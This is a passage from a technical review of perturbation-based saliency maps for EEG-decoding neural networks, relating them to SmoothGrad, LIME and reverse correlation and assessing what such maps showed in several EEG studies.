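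with the slope taken at the perturbed amplitudes. The additive map ranks features by the effect of one more unit of amplitude. The multiplicative map ranks them by the effect of one more per cent.

These rankings can be opposite. Take a score of 0.1 times the 10 Hz amplitude plus 0.5 times the 80 Hz amplitude, in a recording where these amplitudes are 20 and 1:

| | 10 Hz | 80 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.1 | 0.5 |
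| Correlation with additive noise | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Amplitude × slope | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with multiplicative noise | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Both maps are correct descriptions of the same network. In EEG, switching from additive to multiplicative noise tends to shift the emphasis towards low frequencies, where amplitudes are larger. Anyone claiming that a network "relies mainly on high gamma" therefore needs to say which kind of noise produced the map. Neither map accounts for how much an amplitude varies between trials. One could account for this by scaling the noise for each feature by the standard deviation of its amplitude in the recordings.

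### Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME

The gradient version of the map uses the slope at the original trial. Averaging slopes over a neighbourhood is an established method for images. Single gradient maps often look grainy, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) conjectures that the gradients themselves are noisy. It proposes adding noise to an image many times, computing a gradient map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps. By Stein's lemma, SmoothGrad and the covariance of noise and output estimate the same quantity, up to the factor σ².

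LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the resulting outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores. When the perturbations are independent and have equal variance, least squares gives each feature the coefficient cov(εⱼ, Δ)/σ², which is again the average slope.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove this link between the two methods. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ around an input, they show that SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME both converge to

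Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where f is the model and a the noisy input. The perturbation map follows directly. It averages the same covariance over the training trials, and divides by σ · sd(Δ) where the other two methods divide by σ².

| Method | Value for feature j, given enough samples |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope at one input |
| SmoothGrad | Slope averaged over the noise around one input |
| Continuous LIME | The same average, from a linear fit |
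| Perturbation map | This average taken over all training trials, times σ/sd(Δ) |

The result doesn't extend to LIME as people normally use it on images. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which cuts the image into patches and randomly replaces some of them with a reference, such as black or a blurred version of the patch. These changes are large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the distance between a perturbed image and the original is about 0.7 times the length of the original, taken as a vector of pixel values. Standard LIME therefore measures something closer to the effect of removing a patch, and its results depend on the reference. *GLIME* also provides a framework covering several methods, which differ only in how they sample and weight the perturbations. Within it, SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise and equal weights, and the plain gradient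 is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks to zero.

Methods with the same limit can need very different numbers of samples to reach it. Agarwal and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number that SmoothGrad and continuous LIME need. The bound for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for continuous LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their tests, on small networks with at most 15 inputs, the two explanations agreed after about 100 perturbations. That figure doesn't apply to EEG. With equal weights, the correlations in a perturbation map shrink as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, and the chance level shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of perturbations, so n has to be well above d.

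A researcher with access to the network's gradients can therefore often get the same average slopes with less computation, by averaging gradients with respect to the amplitudes at noisy copies of the trials. This also removes the main weakness of the plain gradient version, which measures the slope at only one point on a rippled score. Averaging gradients isn't always better, because the bound for SmoothGrad also grows with the square of the steepest slope. For the rippled score above, single gradients scatter by about 1.4 around their mean of 0.1, so the average of 400 of them has an error of about 0.07, while the covariance from 400 noise samples has an error of less than 0.01.

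These results depend on the noise being independent across features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) applies the same lemma to activations inside language models, where the features vary together and no noise is added. If the activations are Gaussian, their covariance with the output equals their covariance matrix times the average slopes, so recovering the slopes requires multiplying by the inverse of that matrix.

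The companion map from the 2017 study has the same problem because it correlates natural band power with the outputs of the network's units. Suppose the power at each of two electrodes has a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and a unit uses only the first electrode, with a slope of 1. The unit's output has a covariance of 1 with power at the first electrode and 0.8 with power at the second, so the second looks nearly as important even though the unit doesn't use it. If independent noise with the same variance replaced the natural power, the covariances would be 1 and 0.

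### Reverse correlation

Hearing researchers used essentially the same calculation decades before deep networks. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, trace it to de Boer and coworkers, who wanted to separate the filtering of sound in the inner ear from the nonlinear process that generates spikes in the auditory nerve. The experimenter plays white noise, records when a neuron fires, and averages the stretches of noise just before each spike. This average is called the spike-triggered average, and the method is called reverse correlation.

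Rajan and Bialek stress that a theorem justifies the spike-triggered average. If the firing rate depends on one weighted sum of the stimulus values, and the stimulus is Gaussian white noise, the average recovers the weights up to a constant factor, whatever nonlinear function follows the sum. This is because, by Stein's lemma, the average is proportional to the mean slope of the response with respect to each input. If y = h(w·a), where w·a is the weighted sum, the slope for input j is wⱼ · h′(w·a). All inputs share the factor h′, so averaging preserves the proportions of the weights as long as the average of h′ isn't zero. The same holds for a perturbation map if the network computes one weighted sum of the amplitudes and then applies a nonlinear function to it.

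For this kind of neuron, the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. According to *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012), it is enough that all stimulus vectors of the same length are equally likely. Otherwise the average is typically biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Independent Gaussian noise with equal variances meets this condition but independent uniform noise doesn't, so replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise can distort a perturbation map.

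Psychophysicists, who study perception through people's judgements, apply the idea to human observers. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* describes the procedure, which Ahumada introduced. People judge stimuli buried in noise, and the researcher averages the noise from all trials with one response and subtracts the average from all trials with the other. The difference, called a classification image, shows which parts of the stimulus sway the decision. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* states that the image is an unbiased estimate of the observer's weights only if the observer uses a weighted sum, and that with correlated noise the researcher must first multiply by the inverse covariance, as in the formula of Agarwal and colleagues.

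*Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels*, a study of vision, computes the closest equivalent to an amplitude map. It derives classification images from the power spectrum of the noise instead of the noise itself. The images are proportional to the weights an observer gives to different parts of the spectrum, regardless of phase.

The perturbation map still differs from reverse correlation in two ways. A network's graded score carries more information about each perturbation than a person's choice among a few possible answers on each trial. And in a classic reverse correlation experiment the stimulus is noise alone, so the average slope describes how the neuron responds to noise, whereas the perturbation map adds noise to real trials and describes the network's behaviour near those trials.

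Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied methods from both traditions to deep networks, including image classifiers, to get what they call a first-order approximation of what the networks compute. The resulting maps resemble their classes and perform more than twice as well as chance when used as classifiers.

Neurophysiologists have also found that correlation misses some responses of real cells. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond equally to light and dark versions of a pattern. The standard model of such a cell squares the outputs of two filters and adds them, and Samengo and Gollisch point out that its spike-triggered average is exactly zero. *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs* discusses retinal cells that respond both when light gets brighter and when it gets dimmer. These two features cancel in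 the spike-triggered average, so it fails to predict when the cells fire.

Some auditory neurons respond to the power in a frequency band regardless of its phase. No single weighted sum of the sound wave can describe these neurons, as Rajan and Bialek show, but a quadratic function can. An amplitude map can show a rhythm that a voltage map misses for the same reason. Computing the amplitude already involves squaring, so a response that is symmetric in the voltage becomes a simple rise or fall with amplitude.

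For responses that are still symmetric, physiologists use spike-triggered covariance analysis, which compares variances instead of averages. They look for directions in which the stimuli before spikes vary more, or less, than stimuli in general. A rough equivalent for the perturbation map is to correlate the squared noise with the score change. For y = −(a − 5)² at a = 5, this correlation is −1, while the ordinary one is zero. It can be computed from the same perturbed trials without running the network again.

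## Perturbed signals unlike any real recording

A perturbation map shows how a network responds to altered versions of real trials. If the altered trials are very different from real EEG, the map may show responses that never occur when the network decodes a real recording.

### The accuracy check

Even small changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it, so Schirrmeister and colleagues computed each network's accuracy on the perturbed training trials. For every person and every perturbation, this accuracy stayed above 99.5% of the accuracy on the original trials. For example, a network that classified 95% of the original trials correctly would still classify more than 94.5% of the perturbed ones correctly.

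This check rules out noise that flips many decisions, but it doesn't show that the perturbed trials resemble real ones. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, whereas the map uses the size of the change in each score. If four scores go from 8, 0, 0 and 0 to 5, 2, 0 and 0, the predicted label stays the same even though the highest score dropped by 3. Using training trials also makes the check easier to pass, because training pushes the correct class's score well above the others on these trials.

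A perturbed signal can also keep its label and still be unlike any real recording. Suppose a researcher adds a faint 90 Hz hum to one electrode but not to its neighbours. The network might still classify every trial correctly while its scores shift with the hum. A more direct test of realism is to train a second classifier to tell perturbed trials from untouched ones and check whether it does better than chance on new trials.

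### How the noise differs from EEG

The 2017 algorithm draws separate noise for each electrode, but neighbouring electrodes pick up many of the same sources. When one of these sources gets stronger, the amplitudes at both electrodes tend to rise, whereas independent noise moves them in opposite directions half the time.

Suppose the amplitudes at two neighbouring electrodes each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum then has a variance of 3.8, but their difference has a variance of only 0.2. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 at each electrode raises both variances by 2, which increases the variance of the sum by about half but makes the variance of the difference 11 times as large. If a network subtracts one amplitude from the other to remove what they share, the noise produces differences far outside the range in the training data.

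The noise is also independent across frequencies. A 10 Hz rhythm with sharp peaks and rounded troughs gets its shape from additional components at 20 and 30 Hz, so noise on the 20 Hz amplitude alone distorts the wave. Similarly, a half-second burst in a two-second trial is a sum of many neighbouring frequencies that cancel one another outside the burst. Changing their amplitudes independently disturbs this cancellation, so a faint rhythm appears in parts of the trial that were quiet.

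Finally, the noise has the same size at every frequency, although EEG amplitudes fall as frequency rises. Suppose a signal of 500 samples over two seconds has a variance of 1 and amplitudes proportional to 1/f. With the usual unnormalised Fourier transform, its amplitude is about 14 at 10 Hz and 1.7 at 80 Hz. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes the 10 Hz amplitude by about 7% and the 80 Hz amplitude by almost 60%. Across all frequencies, the noise changes the voltage by only about 4.5% of the signal's standard deviation. A network could therefore pass the accuracy check even though the noise heavily distorts the high gamma part of its input.

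In this example, the noise also makes the 80 Hz amplitude negative in about 4% of draws. The inverse Fourier transform treats a negative amplitude as a positive one with its phase shifted by half a cycle, so the perturbation changes the phase, which the algorithm is supposed to leave alone. Setting negative amplitudes to zero prevents this, but then the noise is no longer Gaussian.

Hartmann and colleagues use multiplicative noise, which changes every amplitude by a similar percentage and almost never makes one negative, but also changes what the map estimates. They draw a separate factor for each electrode and frequency, so the noise still doesn't reflect how amplitudes vary together across electrodes and frequencies.

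### Extrapolation with correlated features

Statisticians have studied the same problem in permutation importance, a method that shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much a model's predictions get worse. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women, so the model has to extrapolate to cases that don't exist.

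Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and trained small neural networks, random forests and linear models to predict it. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the neural networks and random forests ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The ranking for the linear models stayed correct, because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere.

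Hooker and Mentch ran a second simulation in which the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. They trained 100 neural networks and compared the predictions. The networks disagreed much more in regions far from the data, where the training examples do little to determine the function.

Shuffling can move a feature across its whole range, while the noise added for a perturbation map usually moves it less. Hooker and Mentch point out that gradients and LIME avoid extrapolation because they measure a model's behavior near real data. The same applies to a perturbation map if the noise is small.

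However, small noise doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose two electrodes have exactly the same amplitude in every real recording. Three networks with the scores y = a₁, y = a₂ and y = 3a₁ − 2a₂ then give identical outputs on all real data. With independent noise, their correlations for the two electrodes are:

- 1 and 0 for the first network;
- 0 and 1 for the second;
- 0.83 and −0.55 for the third.

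All three maps are correct, and making the noise smaller doesn't change them. They differ from one another because they show the effect of changing one electrode without the other, which never happens in the data. Two real electrodes rarely record identical signals, but the more similar their signals are, the less the training data determine how a network divides its weight between them. A researcher can see how much this matters by training several networks from different starting weights and comparing their maps.

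### Noise that follows the data

Despite these problems, one can keep the independent noise because it isolates each feature's effect on the network. The alternative is to draw noise with the same correlations as the data. The perturbed trials then look more like real ones, but a feature can get a high value because of its neighbours' effect on the network.

Two features are enough to show this. Let the score be y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, and let the noise on each amplitude have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The covariances with the score change Δ are

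cov(ε₁, Δ) = w₁ + ρw₂ and cov(ε₂, Δ) = w₂ + ρw₁.

Dividing them by the standard deviation of Δ gives the correlations in the map:

| Weights w₁, w₂ | Map with independent noise | Map with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.90 |
| 1, −0.5 | 0.89, −0.45 | 0.93, 0.68 |
| 1, −1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.22, −0.22 |

With weights of 1 and 0, the unused second electrode gets a value of 0.90, as it would in the companion map. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the second electrode's value has the wrong sign. With weights of 1 and −1, both values are small because most of the noise is common to both electrodes and cancels in the difference.

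Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe the same trade-off for other importance measures. One of their examples has two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and a model that uses only the first, with coefficient β. They score the features with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by comparing the model's output with and without each one. If the missing values come from independent draws, the average squared Shapley values are β² and 0, as they should be. If the draws respect the correlation, the values are

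(1 − 3ρ²/4)β² and ρ²β²/4.

For ρ = 0.9, these are about 0.39β² and 0.20β². As ρ approaches 1, both approach 0.25β², even though the model doesn't use the second feature.

Conditional permutation has a different weakness. It replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features. A feature the model doesn't use correctly scores zero, but one it does use scores in proportion to β²(1 − ρ²), which shrinks as the correlation grows. If two features have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, each scores about 0.02, while an independent feature with a coefficient of only 0.2 scores 0.04. This would be a serious problem for EEG. If the other electrodes predict 95% of the variance in one electrode's amplitude, a linear network's score for that electrode falls to 5% of what it would be without the correlation.

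Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and still recommend methods that stay within the data. Zhu and Apley consider underestimating a feature just as serious as extrapolating. Their argument is stronger when a researcher wants to know which features change a network's output, because an electrode that the network doesn't use should get a value of zero. Correlated noise is better for measuring how the score changes when an amplitude rises along with its neighbours, as it does in real recordings.

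A researcher can get some of the benefits of both by drawing correlated noise and then multiplying the covariances by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, as in the formula of Agarwal and colleagues. This recovers the average slopes at more realistic trials, but with a larger sampling error. With two features and ρ = 0.9, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times as large as with independent noise, so the researcher needs about five times as many perturbations for the same precision. The method also can't separate two electrodes that always have the same values, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse.

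Zhu and Apley's own solution builds on accumulated local effects. For a single feature, the basic version works like this:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each data point, move the feature to the two ends of its interval, leave everything else unchanged, and record the difference in the model's output.
3. Average the differences within each interval and add them up from one interval to the next, which gives a curve.
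4. Use the variance of the curve as the feature's importance.

The changes are small and affect only the feature under study. The curve also shows when a score peaks at a medium amplitude, which a perturbation map can miss. However, the method needs two network outputs per trial and feature. With 880 trials and 25,000 amplitudes, that is 44 million outputs, compared with 352,000 for perturbing every trial 400 times. Treating each of three bands at each of 128 electrodes as one feature would reduce the number to about 676,000.

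Drawing realistic values is also hard. One approach is to predict a feature from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors across data points, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce points outside the data's range. To avoid this, they convert each feature to a Gaussian scale by rank, apply the same procedure, and convert the results back. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the data if the converted features are jointly Gaussian, that is, if a Gaussian copula describes the original features.

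Even if EEG amplitudes met this condition, there are too many of them for the number of trials. With 25,000 amplitudes and 880 trials, an ordinary linear regression can predict each amplitude perfectly from the others within the training data, so there are no errors to shuffle. A researcher would have to assume more, for example that each amplitude depends only on those at nearby electrodes and frequencies.

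### Replacement signals for EEG

Two EEG papers replace parts of the signal with something more plausible than random noise. *Rethinking Saliency Map* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. First, the meaning of an EEG value depends on its context. A sudden rise may matter only because the signal around it is quiet, and a difference between the two sides of the head may indicate an emotional state. Second, abnormal inputs can trigger nonsensical outputs because the network has learned only from normal ones.

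They criticise earlier work, including the 2017 study, for perturbing individual frequency bands. That description doesn't quite fit the 2017 algorithm, which adds noise to all the amplitudes at once, but their concern about abnormal inputs still applies to it.

Their context-aware method learns a mask, with a number m between 0 and 1 for every electrode and time step. The perturbed value is

x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·p,

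where x is the original value and p combines an average over neighbouring time steps with an average over neighbouring electrodes. An optimiser adjusts the mask to keep the network's output as close as possible to the original, so values near 1 mark the parts of the signal that the network needs. The replacement is still not fully realistic, because averaging removes fast rhythms. The time average covers 15 samples, which at 250 samples per second would completely cancel a rhythm of about 16.7 Hz.

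Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, mask frequencies instead. They argue that EEG frequencies are coupled, so an explanation has to consider them together. A small network computes the replacement for each frequency from the whole spectrum of the trial. Because recordings from the same person tend to be similar, training also includes a "target alignment loss", which pulls the replacement towards the recordings of the person whose average signal is closest to the trial.

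A replacement that depends on the rest of the trial can preserve the information it should remove. In the extreme case, the replacement is identical to the original, so the mask can be zero everywhere without changing the output. The method discourages this by penalising the size of the mask and the replacement. But if the replacement for alpha at C3 closely follows alpha at neighbouring electrodes, the output may hardly change. This compensation effect would then make C3 look unimportant even if the network relies on it.

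Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the alignment loss on a network that classifies emotions. They estimated how likely the perturbed signals were under the distribution of the originals, and the log-likelihood rose from −90.66 without the alignment loss to −77.23 with it. They give no score for untouched recordings, so it is unclear how realistic the signals produced with the alignment loss are. To judge the explanations, they measured how much accuracy fell when they set the frequencies that the mask marked as important to zero. The drop barely changed, from 0.358 to 0.364. More realistic perturbations may therefore have made little difference to which frequencies the method identified, but setting frequencies to zero also produces unrealistic signals. They acknowledge that their method still doesn't match perturbations to the original data well.

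## What the maps showed in networks trained on real recordings

Schirrmeister and colleagues computed their main maps on the High-Gamma Dataset, their own recordings of 14 people as they moved their left hand, right hand or both feet, or rested. On average, the deep network classified 92.5% of test trials correctly, compared with 91.2% for filter bank common spatial patterns, the older method based on band power.

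### Frequencies that affect the class scores

Averaging the correlations over all electrodes gives each class one curve across frequencies. For the rest class, the correlations are positive in alpha and beta and negative in gamma, so the score for rest goes up when alpha or beta gets stronger. This fits physiology, because both rhythms weaken during movement. For the three movement classes, the correlations are negative from 20 to 30 Hz. Averaging can hide effects in the curves for the two hands, because positive correlations on one side of the head cancel negative ones on the other.

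Schirrmeister and colleagues averaged the absolute correlations over all classes and electrodes. The resulting profile has clear peaks in the alpha, beta and high gamma bands. They compared it with results from common spatial patterns, an older method that uses no neural network, which they applied to two classes and one frequency band at a time. Its accuracies peak at similar frequencies.

The match is good evidence that the network responds to frequencies that separate the classes in these recordings. It doesn't show that the signals at those frequencies come from the brain, since common spatial patterns can pick up muscle or eye signals just as easily. The relative heights of the peaks also mean little, because noise of a fixed size is a larger relative change at high frequencies, where natural amplitudes are small.

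### Scalp maps of the four classes

In high gamma, the map for each hand is positive over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head, which means that more high gamma at those electrodes raises the score for that hand. Schirrmeister and colleagues say that the maps follow the layout of the motor cortex, which has separate areas for the hands and the feet, and that no earlier visualization of a scalp EEG decoder had shown this for high gamma.

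The alpha map for right-hand movement is positive over the right motor cortex, so more alpha there raises the score for that movement. This is odd because alpha in the recordings falls on both sides of the head during right-hand movements. Schirrmeister and colleagues note this and suggest that the network may be reducing noise common to both sides.

They also compared the perturbation maps with maps of the class differences in the data. The high gamma perturbation maps for hand movements are highly focal, while the class differences are spread more widely over the head. But they report no measure of how focal each map is, and the maps are hard to compare by eye because each perturbation map has its own colour scale, while the class-difference maps share one scale per frequency band.

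The companion maps, which correlate natural band power with the outputs of the network's units, look more like the class differences. This resemblance grows from layer to layer, and the correlation between the units' outputs and the class labels rises almost linearly with depth. Any accurate network would tend to produce this pattern, because its later layers encode the class.

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation Neural Network for Motor Imagery EEG Decoding* (2020) provides a partial replication with a different network architecture. The network learned from the labelled trials of 13 people to decode those of the fourteenth, and its average accuracy was 95.3%. Its maps again show opposite patterns for alpha and high gamma over the hand areas, and positive correlations in alpha and beta for the rest class. The paper presents these plausible maps as a sign that the network is reliable.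 They suggest that the result doesn't depend on one architecture, but the 2017 study also used the High-Gamma Dataset, so any artefact in those recordings could affect both sets of maps.

### Phase and amplitude from layer to layer

Hartmann and colleagues used the same dataset to find where in the network amplitude information appears. Their 14 networks had a mean test accuracy of 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. They numbered the layers they studied 1 to 4. Their high gamma band, 50–100 Hz, is wider than the one in the 2017 study.

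Sensitivity to phase is highest in layer 1 and falls with depth, while sensitivity to amplitude only becomes noticeable in layer 2. Each band loses its phase sensitivity in a particular layer, and its amplitude sensitivity levels off in the same layer:

| Band | Layer where phase sensitivity vanishes and amplitude sensitivity levels off |
|---|---|
| High gamma | 2 |
| Beta | 3 |
| Alpha | 4 |

High gamma followed this pattern in all 14 people. In four of them, phase sensitivity for alpha had already vanished in layer 3, together with beta.

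A second analysis without perturbation gave a similar order. For each filter, Hartmann and colleagues collected the stretches of EEG that produced its highest outputs, took the median of these stretches at each time point, and fitted a sine wave to it. In layer 1, the fitted frequencies lie in all three bands. High gamma disappears in layer 2 and beta in layer 3, and alpha becomes much rarer in layer 4. Some filters in layer 4 respond best to more complex shapes, such as an oscillation that starts flat and then grows.

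Hartmann and colleagues conclude that early layers detect waves with a specific phase, and that later layers combine these detections into a measure of amplitude. They also describe individual layers as specialised for particular frequency bands. The first conclusion fits both analyses well, but the apparent specialisation probably comes partly from the architecture. After each of these layers, a pooling step keeps the largest of three neighbouring values, so each pooled value covers roughly 3, 9 or 27 samples of the original signal after one, two or three steps. At 250 samples per second, one cycle takes about 3 samples at 80 Hz, 12 at 20 Hz and 25 at 10 Hz. Once the pooled stretch is about as long as a cycle, it contains a peak wherever the cycle starts, so pooling removes most of the phase information.

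An untrained network with the same pooling steps might therefore lose phase information in much the same order. Hartmann and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network. Training seems to matter too, because four people's networks lost alpha phase a layer early.

### Reactions to errors

Völker and colleagues mapped their error-detecting networks for two tasks. In the letter task, 31 people pressed buttons, and an error was a press with the wrong hand. In the other task, four people controlled a robot by choosing commands from a menu with their brain signals, and an error was a wrong step in the menu. For the letter task, the networks averaged 84.1% accuracy on new trials from the same person.

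In both tasks, the voltage maps were strongest 300 to 500 milliseconds after the error. A higher voltage at central and fronto-central electrodes, around the top of the head and slightly forward, raised the score for an error. The timing matches the Pe, a known component of the brain's response to mistakes. The maps for the letter task also showed widespread effects between 600 and 800 milliseconds. The maps for the menu task had an early peak at the back of the head, possibly because people could notice these errors only by seeing them.

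The amplitude maps differed more. Both sets of networks relied mostly on low frequencies, but in the letter task a fall in alpha towards the left front of the head raised the error score, while in the menu task a fall at the back of the head did.

Völker and colleagues then trained a network on one task and tested it on the other. With 64 electrodes, accuracy was 48.1% in one direction and 42.5% in the other, while chance was 50%. They suggest that the differences between the amplitude maps may explain the failure. This is possible, but nobody could have firmly predicted the failure from the maps, since the voltage maps for the two tasks agree in the period when they are strongest. A linear classifier also failed, with accuracies of 50.0% and 49.9%, so the cause may be a difference in how people's brains respond to the two kinds of error rather than something specific to these networks.

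### People watching robots

The table lists the three robot tasks for which Behncke and colleagues computed voltage maps, the last from their 2018 paper. For each task, it gives the accuracies for two time windows, with times measured from the start of the video.

| Task of the network | People | Accuracy | Strongest correlations | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pours a drink or spills it | 5 | 78.2%, 71.9% | Back of the head, around 3.1 and 3.7 s | Differences in visual processing |
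| Robot lifts a ball or drops it | 12 | 59.6%, 64.6% | Widespread, with a sharp onset around 4.75 s | Perhaps the mirror neuron system |
| Which robot is in the video | 12 | 78.3%, 73.8% | Front and back of the head, around 3.2 and 5.0 s | Visual processing, perhaps also the mirror neuron system |

The mirror neuron system is a group of brain areas that are active both when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it.

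The timing is the most convincing part of these results. In the ball task, the correlations begin around the moment when success or failure first becomes apparent, well before the viewer sees whether the ball leaves the ground. Behncke and colleagues checked whether the peaks coincide with large differences between the images in the videos, and found no obvious relation. Their measure adds up differences between pixels, so it could miss small but important details, such as liquid running over the edge of a glass.

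The explanations involving brain systems go much further than the measurements, and Behncke and colleagues call the one for the ball task speculative. A voltage map shows which electrodes affect the score, but many sources could produce the same pattern. The frontal peak for telling the two robots apart is especially hard to interpret, because frontal electrodes are closest to the eyes and could have picked up eye movements. The ball-task networks were also wrong on more than a third of trials, so even a correct map describes a fairly poor decoder.

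### Pathological EEG

Clinical recordings allow a different comparison, because neurologists have described in words what they saw. In *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization of EEG pathology*, Schirrmeister, Gemein and colleagues (2017) trained networks to distinguish pathological from normal EEG in about 3,000 recordings from Temple University Hospital. The deep network reached 85.4% accuracy and a shallow one, designed to use band power, reached 84.5%, compared with 78.8% in the only earlier published result.

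For both networks, the score for pathological EEG rose with the amplitudes in delta (0–4 Hz) and theta (4–8 Hz) on both sides of the head and fell with the amplitudes in beta and low gamma. Pathological recordings also have more power at low frequencies and less in beta and low gamma than normal ones. The medical reports are consistent with this, since "slowing" and "temporal" are among the ten most common words in the reports on pathological recordings and never occur in the reports on normal ones.

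The study cautiously concludes that the networks used delta and theta power, especially at temporal electrodes, "possibly alongside other features". The agreement with the reports is not very surprising, because the neurologists looked at the same EEG and their judgement determined what counted as pathological. If they often labelled a recording pathological because of slowing, an accurate network should respond to slowing.

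The networks' mistakes provide some evidence independent of the maps. The words "small" and "amount" appeared 15.5 times as often in reports on pathological recordings that the networks missed as in reports on those they classified correctly. Neurologists had often used these words for mild abnormalities, such as a "small amount of temporal slowing". Networks that respond to the degree of slowing would likely miss such cases.

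### Brain age

In *Brain age revisited*, Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a person's age, using only non-pathological recordings from the same hospital. On new non-pathological recordings, its mean absolute error was 6.6 years.

To see where on the head the network was sensitive, they computed amplitude gradients instead of adding noise. They did this separately for pathological and non-pathological recordings and averaged the results over five training runs, so the maps depend less on the random starting weights of a single network.

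Gemein and colleagues describe the areas with large gradients as the most informative for decoding age, but another part of the signal could be just as informative without the network using it. The maps for pathological recordings need even more caution, because the network had never trained on such recordings and its mean error on them was 12.85 years.

### Alpha in EEG foundation models

Recent work on EEG foundation models (large networks pretrained on many recordings) shows that the size of a perturbation can easily distort a result. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, studied two such models and one pretrained on images. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often name a unit after a concept if removing that concept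 from the input changes the unit's activity.

Cao and colleagues removed the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from the EEG and measured the average change in the units' activity. As a control, they removed an equally wide band (30–34 Hz). Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha had on average 7.33 times the effect of removing the control band.

But alpha is much stronger than activity at 30–34 Hz, so removing it changes the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore scaled down the larger change in each trial to match the smaller one. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations. The average was 1.81 for one EEG model, 1.41 for the other and 1.02 for the image model.

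Even the matched result depends on how one measures the size of an effect. When they divided the original effects by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, and alpha had the smaller effect in all 27 combinations. They conclude only that the units are somewhat more sensitive to alpha than to this one control band. They say the experiment doesn't identify any unit as an "alpha feature".

The alpha peak in the 2017 frequency profile doesn't have this problem, because the noise is the same size at every frequency. Multiplicative noise, by contrast, changes alpha more than high gamma. This would affect a claim that a layer responds more to alpha than to high gamma, but it doesn't undermine the main result of Hartmann and colleagues, which compares the same frequency in different layers.

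### Brain signals or artefacts

The 2017 maps were meant partly to verify that the networks use brain signals. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that the two kinds of map together show that the deep network learned to use band power with a plausible distribution over the head. They think this also indicates that the network was not relying primarily on artefacts.

Two results give good reason to accept this for hand movements. The high gamma maps are strongest over the motor cortex opposite the moving hand, whereas a network that relied mainly on signals from the eyes should produce maps with strong effects at the front of the head. Accuracy also barely depended on the lowest frequencies. A deep network newly trained with the 4 Hz filter reached 91.4%, compared with 92.5% without it.

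The maps are less suited to ruling out a partial contribution from the eyes. The published scalp maps cover only alpha, beta and high gamma, so they leave out everything below 7 Hz. The frequency profile does cover lower frequencies, but additive noise can make a large, slow signal look unimportant. Suppose the amplitude of an eye signal at 3 Hz differs by 20 units between two classes, while a high gamma amplitude differs by 0.2 units. A network with a weight of 0.05 on the eye signal and 5 on high gamma would get the same change in score from each. But in the perturbation map, the correlation for high gamma would be 100 times as large.

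### Agreement with physiology as a test

Schirrmeister and colleagues examined band power because decades of research had linked it to movement, and they write that they had clear expectations about which features would separate the classes. Agreement with physiology is therefore a rather weak test. They drew scalp maps only for bands in which they expected an effect, so the maps could not show a surprising feature in another band.

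A plausible map is also likely if the network combines brain signals with artefacts. Suppose such a map appeared 95% of the time if the network used only brain signals, and 60% of the time if it also used eye movements. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should be only about 61% confident, after seeing the map, that the network uses brain signals alone.

One could predict before computing the maps that the high gamma maps for the left and right hand would be roughly mirror images, and they could easily have turned out otherwise. The robot studies had no comparably specific prediction. Behncke and colleagues linked effects at the back of the head to vision and widespread effects to the mirror neuron system, but it is hard to think of a pattern that could not be explained in this way.

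The method doesn't produce plausible maps for every network, though. Behncke and colleagues found that the amplitude maps for their networks that decode a robot's success or failure looked noisy, and left them out of the paper. In the ball task, the older band-power method had performed close to chance, so a clear amplitude map would have been suspicious.

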